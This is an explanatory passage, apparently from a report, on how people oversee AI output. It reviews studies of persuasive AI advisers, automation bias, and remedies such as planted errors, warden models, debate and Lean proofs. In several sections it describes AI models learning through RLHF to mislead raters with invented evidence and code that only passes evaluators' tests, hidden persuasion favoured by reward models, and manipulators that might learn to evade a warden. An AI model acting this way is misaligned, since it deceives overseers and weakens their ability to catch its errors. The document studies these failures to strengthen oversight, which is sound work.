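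An explanation can still help her decide where to look. "I removed nine duplicate rows" is poor evidence that the rows were duplicates, but it identifies a change she can check in the table. A statement that the agent carefully cleaned the data gives her no specific change to check. In mathematics, unusually, the system's own argument can be enough, because a separate program can check every step of a formal proof.

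## Experiments on people judging persuasive AI answers

An overseer who can open a source, as with the table of floods at Harwick, doesn't have to rely on how convincing an answer sounds. But often she has only the answer, her own knowledge and some memory of how the system did before. Researchers can recreate this second situation in an experiment, where they know which answers are wrong and the participants don't.

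### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to rely on a good AI adviser and ignore a bad one. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first experiment they got 49% right, no better than guessing.

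Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The instructions warned participants that it might not always be correct. Depending on the participant, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

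| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, in conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students, in conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: adults, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: adults, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

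In Experiment 1, students were told the correct answer after every conversation, and the adviser's record affected how many of them followed its advice. In Experiment 2, students weren't told the correct answers, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The researchers expected about 40% of students to switch answers by chance on the fifth question, because it was the one each student had been least sure of.

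Experiment 3 used a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser still talked 48% of students out of the right answer. The consistently right adviser did so with 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 67% in Experiment 3 is also a failure. Those students had correctly learned that their adviser was reliable, but two-thirds of them then followed its wrong advice on a question they had got right by themselves. Feedback protected only the students whose adviser had a bad record.

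Experiment 4 added other participants as human advisers. A good track record helped the AI adviser far more than it helped the human advisers. Even in the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI adviser and lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

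People judged the adviser's reliability more accurately than their behaviour suggested. In Experiment 1, students whose adviser had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its next answer. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that people were swayed by a deepfake detector they distrusted. Students also couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

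The finding about missing feedback comes only from undergraduates at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 got feedback. Nobody earned more for being right, and the conversations in Experiment 1 averaged just over a minute. An overseer who could lose her licence would presumably try harder, but she would also be less likely than these students to find out within minutes whether she had been right.

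### Why a track record isn't enough

A radiologist may learn of a missed tumour months later, and an arbitrator may never learn that an award was wrong. Even an overseer who gets prompt feedback needs it on many answers to see a mistake if the system rarely errs. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, five answers with feedback, as in these experiments, would include no errors about 90% of the time. The overseer would need feedback on 149 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

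Once she knows the record, she can use it to decide how readily to accept the system's answers in general. In signal detection theory, this is a change in her response bias. She needs sensitivity to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and the experiments give a rough measure of that too. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments, AI advisers persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If rejecting a false answer counts as a hit and rejecting a true one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.3, lower than all the figures for synthetic media given earlier, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.4. The comparison is loose, because these participants always began by disagreeing with the adviser and many were answering questions they found hard.

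Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage of arguing for the truth was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An overseer is also most likely to consult an AI system about things she doesn't know well, where the truth seems to have little advantage.

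Some of the advantage may have come from language models abandoning their assigned answer, which they did in 8% of the conversations where it was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. They were especially likely to abandon the false claim that a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its ten-day size on day five, rather than day nine. GPT-4.5 made all of these concessions. GPT-5, which replaced it in Experiment 4, made none in 702 conversations, but the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

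Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The system could raise or lower belief substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. However, large changes in belief were more common when the system argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it.

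### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Several years before these experiments, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave people a task closer to a fact-checker's. They had 80 online workers check claims using either a search engine or a language model that assessed each claim and explained its assessment. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues warned against replacing the reading of retrieved passages with such explanations, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

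Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues helps separate the effect of an argument from the effect of a bare verdict. Some students saw only a message from the AI assistant stating the supposed answer, while others could discuss it with the assistant. On the last question, where that answer was always wrong, 17% of those who saw only the message switched, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it. The discussion mostly gave the model more opportunity to persuade students, even though they could also use it to ask questions and find contradictions in a bad argument.

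The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing clinicians the AI's rationale does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Clinicians also defer more to the AI when its recommendations are harder to check independently.

People behave differently when they can inspect the evidence. The 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* had the dataset behind an article and AI tools for checking its claims. Some started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both together. They mainly used charts of the data to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. Disagreement between tools therefore gave them a kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues' students lacked.

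#### Doctors and radiologists

Qazi and colleagues' randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

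Doctors given AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors in those three cases caused the whole gap, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

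The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than their baseline. Whether a tool does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong, and three flawed cases in six is a very high rate.

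More experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced ones it fell from 82% to 46%.

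The radiologists could check a suggestion against the mammogram in front of them. Those who deferred to a wrong suggestion either didn't check it or checked it and let the suggestion settle a doubtful case. Many of the journalists who relied on a detector did so after their other checks had failed, so better sources would help them more than the radiologists.

### How a model learns what raters miss

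The planted errors in these studies came from researchers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training could make a model's errors harder to catch without anybody intending it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on raters' choices. It usually works like this:

1. People judge a sample of the model's answers, often quickly.
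2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes many new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely, and the last two steps repeat many times.

Raters mark down the errors they notice, so those errors become rarer. An error that raters usually miss lowers the model's score little or not at all. Making a wrong answer more convincing can raise its score just as correcting it would. This can happen even if the model has no aim of deceiving anyone.

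A made-up example shows how approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of answers with an obvious error and 80% of answers with a hidden error. If training replaces the obvious errors in 20 answers with hidden ones, raters would approve about 16 of those answers instead of 4, although all 20 would still be wrong.

| | Answers before | Approved before | Answers after | Approved after |
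|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Obvious error | 40 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Hidden error | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| **Total** | **100** | **61** | **100** | **73** |

Half of the 100 answers are still wrong, but raters now accept 28 of the 50 wrong ones, up from 16, which raises approval by 12 points. They spot each kind of error just as well as before, so the wrong answers must now contain more of the kinds they miss more often. Retesting them on old material would therefore show no change.

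#### What happened to the raters

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

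| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Less effort can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

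On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more believable and contained fewer contradictions. In programming, the researchers had no large collection of human judgments, so they imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs then often passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests that were new to the model. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which pushed people to rely on tests.

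When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem. The size of the effect is less certain. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to depend heavily on the model's argument. The models were also very small by current standards.

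Later evidence suggests that when a model uses an easily recognised persuasion tactic less, a less recognisable one can remain. In Jones and colleagues' study, advisers that used flattery in their first message were more likely to persuade people. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 used misleading statements more often (84% against 66%), and the people coding the transcripts agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. The researchers had told both models to persuade, and the comparison does not show that training on approval caused the change.

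Accidental errors may also need different detection methods from deliberate ones. Wen and colleagues tested a technique that reads a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their own model, whose errors arose by accident. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with AI assistance also did not do significantly better than chance at spotting deliberately corrupted research.

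### Whether forgers learn in the same way

A forger also learns what gets caught, but much more slowly. A newsroom that declines a fake doesn't explain why, and a fake that spreads may have succeeded only because nobody checked it. Forgers probably learn most from published debunks. DW's list of flaws in the SalamPix street scene, for example, would be useful to whoever made it.

People may learn slowly even from detailed feedback. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave about eight hours of coaching to 43 elite debaters who had been less persuasive than an AI system. The debaters could see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one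 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Debating differs from forgery, and eight hours is short, but a model in training can make far more scored attempts than a person could.

A forger with software could generate thousands of pictures, run each through a detector and keep those that pass, or train a generator on the detector's scores. His fakes would then pass because of the detector's weaknesses, much as Wen and colleagues' programs passed because the evaluators' tests were simple. They might not fool a journalist who phones the supposed photographer, because they weren't selected or trained to pass that check. An overseer gains the same advantage by using evidence that the model's raters didn't use.

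An AI developer, unlike a forger, usually wants the output to be right. The developer can also change what the training rewards, while a newsroom has no such influence over the people trying to fool it.

### One persuasive conversation and eight weeks of hints

Two large studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how far AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rate it again. The AI moved opinion about 13 percentage points further than a chat on a neutral topic. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved it about 8 points further, with paid preparation and cash prizes as incentives.

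The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

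The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so checking 37 claims in that time would leave about 23 seconds for each. An overseer reading a long AI report has the same difficulty unless she can take more time. Adding claims makes the report more persuasive and slower to verify, whether or not the claims are true.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured persuasion during everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions after a four-week period to get used to it. One version quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation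 shifted it by 21 points in another group.

The hidden arguments appeared rarely. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to that version never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was roughly twice as large as in the whole group, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

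The two studies therefore agree that a sustained argument can be very persuasive, and Velez and colleagues add that most people rarely have one with a chatbot. An overseer can't count on that rarity to protect her, because her job is to read the system's case every time, and the case concerns the decision she has to make. She also decides soon after reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again after a median of ten months, but that decline wouldn't help an arbitrator who had already signed the award.

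She may be more guarded than participants in either study, since she knows the output could be wrong and has a duty to look for errors. Neither study tested people whose job was to check the AI. Both also measured opinions about policy, where being persuaded isn't necessarily a mistake.

An organisation that reviews many outputs can find patterns that one overseer cannot see in a single draft. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion must appear somewhere in a chatbot's output, so auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change in slant. Their participants noticed a little without help, as they rated the persuasive version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

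Training on users' approval might favour persuasion that users don't notice over persuasion that they do. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from real conversations, generated replies under the hidden and the open instructions, and scored them with a reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences. The replies with hidden persuasion scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

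## Trials of methods for reducing reviewers' errors

Researchers have tried several ways to help reviewers check evidence or AI output more accurately. Most participants in the best trials were online volunteers, analysts or examiners from other fields, and none were professional fact-checkers or people who oversee AI for a living. Some trials measured only one of the two kinds of error, which can make a method look better than it is.

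### Teaching people to spot fakes

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and gave most of them one of five short lessons. One group read tips on five kinds of flaw: odd anatomy, an overly polished look, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows or reflections, and culturally implausible scenes. The other groups got the same tips with example pictures, a timed game of finding the flaws, ten practice images with feedback, or a paragraph on how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated. Those who came back two weeks later judged 15 more.

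| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Flaw-finding game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips made a reliable difference. Practice with feedback did not help, although feedback had helped students in Jones and colleagues' study to recognise a bad adviser. Ten images are probably too few to learn from if nobody points out the flaws.

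Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test of this was inconclusive. Participants who saw the illustrated tips recognised four percentage points fewer real images than people who had no lesson, and the true drop could be as large as nine points. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the average rates, rose from about 1.3 to 1.5. If people had learned nothing but had become suspicious enough to flag 20% of real images, they would have caught about 67% of the fakes. Perhaps six points of the 13-point rise in fakes caught therefore came from suspicion and seven from learning.

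Two weeks later, the illustrated tips gave a benefit of only five points, which could be due to chance. About 30% of the participants had dropped out by then, so the study could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit.

The lessons are short enough for a newsroom to repeat regularly, but it would need to update the examples. Otherwise, its staff might rely on outdated signs, like the fact-checker who trusted a picture because the hand had five fingers. The lessons are of very little use to an overseer, who already knows that AI produced what she is reading. Training in where to look for evidence, such as lateral reading, probably stays useful for longer and suits both fact-checkers and overseers.

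### Hiding context until after the examination

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, with Charlton and Péron, tested how background information affects forensic examiners. They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. In fact, each examiner had declared the pair a match in a real case about five years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information, and only one stood by the earlier verdict.

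Five people is a tiny sample, and few examiners receive such a strong hint. In a more realistic test, *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011), 17 DNA analysts examined the evidence from a real criminal case without knowing the background. The original analysts, who knew it, had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect. One of the 17 agreed, four found the evidence inconclusive, and 12 excluded him. Differences in the laboratories' standards could explain some of the disagreement.

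Dror and other researchers propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features. She sees the suspect's print only afterward, and records any changes to her first description. The two experiments are good evidence that context can sway experts, but neither tested this procedure or measured how many errors it would prevent.

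A newsroom could do something similar by asking a colleague to work out where and when a picture was taken before reading the caption. In the Oregon case, an editor could have examined the two flag videos without knowing which came from End Wokeness and which from the candidate's supporter. She would have needed to learn the sources eventually, because who supplied a video is also evidence.

An overseer can use the same idea by writing down her own answer before she reads the system's. This takes a lot of time, since she has to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save her. It may not protect her much either. Jones and colleagues' participants gave their own answers first, and AI advisers still talked 71% of them into false answers. Her written answer does at least let a colleague see where she changed her mind.

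### Listing rival explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence fits or contradicts each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

The Oregon outlet could have listed three explanations for its conflicting videos:

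- Someone altered End Wokeness's clip.
- Someone altered the supporter's clip.
- Somebody turned the flag round during the event.

End Wokeness's record of false claims makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't contradict the others. Fai's statement that she would never display a flag upside down fits all three, because she might not have noticed that it was upside down. Only Hoodo Mohamed's recollection counts against the second, and a witness can misremember a flag. The exercise would have made it obvious that the outlet needed a full recording.

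Trials of the method are discouraging. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with others from the same cohort who used whatever approach they liked. Both groups estimated how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using evidence from which the researchers could calculate the right answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate.

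Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, studied how analysts did such a task. Those using the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Each paper covers about 50 analysts, probably the same ones, so the two are closer to one trial than to two.

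The method may have failed partly because counting contradictions gives weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. The tribe task also supplied all the evidence, whereas in an investigation the main benefit of listing explanations may be that it suggests what to look for next. These trials didn't test that benefit. For an open-source investigator with a week to spare, the list takes about an hour and seems worth making. An overseer reading an AI report could list explanations that the report omits, but the trials give no reason to expect that scoring them in a table will make her more accurate.

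Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61% and required no training.

### Planting known fakes

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, a practice known as threat image projection. Soon afterwards, it tells the screener that the weapon was a test, whether or not she spotted it. Managers learn what share of the test weapons she catches, and she sees weapons more often than she would if she saw only what passengers carry.

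The second benefit matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to counter this in the laboratory, and most failed. Short bursts of practice worked when targets were common during the practice and participants got full feedback. Participants then kept to a better standard even after targets became rare and the feedback stopped. The participants were volunteers, and the experiments lasted only hours.

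Planted errors could also help a manager estimate how many mistakes are missing from an overseer's log. Suppose an overseer reviews 5,000 drafts in a month and logs 40 real mistakes. The manager also mixes in 100 drafts with known mistakes, and she catches 60 of them. If she catches real mistakes at the same rate, there were about 67 in total, and she missed about 27. With only 100 planted drafts, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the total could be between 57 and 80.

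The estimate depends on the planted mistakes being as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted mistakes but only 20% of the system's own, the system actually made 200 mistakes. Such a gap is likely if the manager plants wrong dates while the model's training has favoured errors that reviewers miss, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The system's own past mistakes are better test material, especially those that one reviewer approved and a later check caught.

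The 100 planted drafts would raise the share of faulty drafts only from about 1.3% to 3.3%, which may be too little to change how readily she objects. A weekly practice session in which half the drafts are faulty would be closer to what Wolfe and colleagues tested. It would also be safer for a newsroom, where a fake planted in the live picture feed could end up on the front page. The main drawbacks are the work of preparing the material and the time it takes from reviewers.

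### A second reviewer

If each of two reviewers misses 40% of fakes and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will still miss 40%, and the second salary has bought nothing. Most pairs probably fall somewhere between. When both miss a share *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes:

$$\text{share both miss} = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

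With *p* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, they miss 28% together.

These figures assume that one objection is enough to reject an item. That rule also increases false rejections. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of authentic items, and their errors are independent, together they will reject 19%. A newsroom that required both to object would cut this to 1% but would let through 64% of the fakes.

Two reviewers are more likely to make the same mistake if the second can see the first's verdict, or if both rely on the same photo agency. Discussion between them could reduce this risk or increase it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Some then discussed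 their answers in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Combining judges' separate answers by majority vote gave the right result 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Carro and colleagues describe voting as the most successful way to use several judges, because these figures are almost 20 points higher than those for votes taken before the debate. But individual judges were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate rather than from adding judges.

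In a trial of panels of AI judges, three copies of one model became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A panel of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. A second AI reviewer should therefore be a different model from the first, and preferably from the system under review.

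Discussion seems more useful when reviewers have noticed different things. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers in different pairs was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards, though the second figure counts only judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, a mistake that a colleague can quickly correct. However, strong judgements may concern easier cases, which could explain the rise, and reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

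In practice, newsrooms and AI overseers could have two reviewers write down their verdicts separately and talk only if they differ. This still roughly doubles the labour, so an organisation without enough staff to do it for everything could reserve it for judgements the first reviewer is unsure about. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

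### Help from another AI system

#### A model that warns the person

In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while discussing each with an AI system. In two of the decisions, the system had a hidden goal, such as steering them to a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block or change anything.

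The manipulative system succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden also made people warier of honest help, and the honest system's success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. That task also had the smallest drop in successful manipulation, 19 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

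Half of the conversations in this experiment were manipulative, which is presumably a far higher share than most people encounter. If a share *p* of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents about 35*p* bad decisions per 100 conversations and causes about 8.6(1 − *p*). If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a warden with these error rates would therefore do more harm than good when *p* is below about 20%. If a successful manipulation is ten times as harmful as refusing good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense when an agent asks for access to someone's files than when it recommends a restaurant.

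Cost is not much of an obstacle. Wachowiak and colleagues spent $1,050 on model access for 16,212 simulated conversations and their preliminary tests. Wardens much weaker than the manipulative model worked nearly as well as equally strong ones. The manipulator succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weaker wardens and 10.8% against the equally strong ones, compared with 34.7% without a warden. But nobody had trained the manipulative models to get past a warden. If a developer rewarded a model for conversations in which the warden stayed silent, the model might learn to hide its manipulation better.

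The participants were members of the public. An overseer who already expects errors might benefit less from the warden, and a journalist would benefit mainly when using a chatbot, because the warden could not check a photograph or phone a witness.

#### Two models arguing

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims, so the person doesn't have to find them alone. Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

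The researchers balanced each group so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject, and the other groups started at 50% to 52%. The debate group's lower start may have been due to chance. If so, its rise could overstate how much the debate helped. Its judges still did only a little better than guessing in the end. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, also found debate more helpful than a single adviser. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% overall, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

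Both studies suggest that an overseer should read more than the system's own case for its answer. In the version of debate that Carro and colleagues used, the overseer reads up to 600 extra words per decision, which is little work compared with adding a second human reviewer. But one of the two answers in that experiment was always true. In real oversight both systems could be wrong, and an overseer who expects one of them to be right might never look for a third answer.

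A newsroom could have one model argue that a video is authentic and another that it is fake. Neither model would have information about who filmed it, so it would be a mistake to judge the video's authenticity by which argument is better. The exchange might still reveal something to check, such as the weather on the day the video was supposedly filmed.

#### Models as reviewers

Letting a model do the reviewing would be much cheaper. Baig and colleagues tested this on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that their results could be explained by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers'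 preferences could also be wrong, since nobody knows which of these projects would have succeeded.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a task with a more definite right answer. They took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers, introduced a flaw into a copy of each, and asked models to pick the sounder version. Opus 5 was right 77.9% of the time. Only about 86% of the 1,858 pairs were valid, according to a human check, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 93%.

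The models tended to prefer a flawed plan if it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and their choice often depended on which plan they read first. A human reviewer might well be misled by the same qualities, in which case a model is a poor second reviewer for persuasive output. A model can still find some flaws with little effort, and swapping the order of the plans shows which of its verdicts change with the order.

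### Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting its author

The remedies so far try to improve the reviewer's judgement. In mathematics, the author can instead supply a proof that a computer can check. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules and from results it has already accepted. If an argument replaced −(*a* − *b*) with −*a* − *b* instead of −*a* + *b*, a tired reader could easily miss the wrong sign. Lean would reject the step however well the author had explained it.

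On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

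As a trial of Lean, this is very weak evidence. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and 55% of the papers had no code, so the error would more likely than not have fallen among those papers even if Lean made no difference. The case for the method rests instead on how it works, and even that has limits, because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee and could have others.

A more common problem is that the code may prove something other than what the paper claims. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass. A mistake that weakened the statement instead could make it much easier to prove than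 the real theorem, and Lean would accept that proof.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" would have been misled about 13% of the time.

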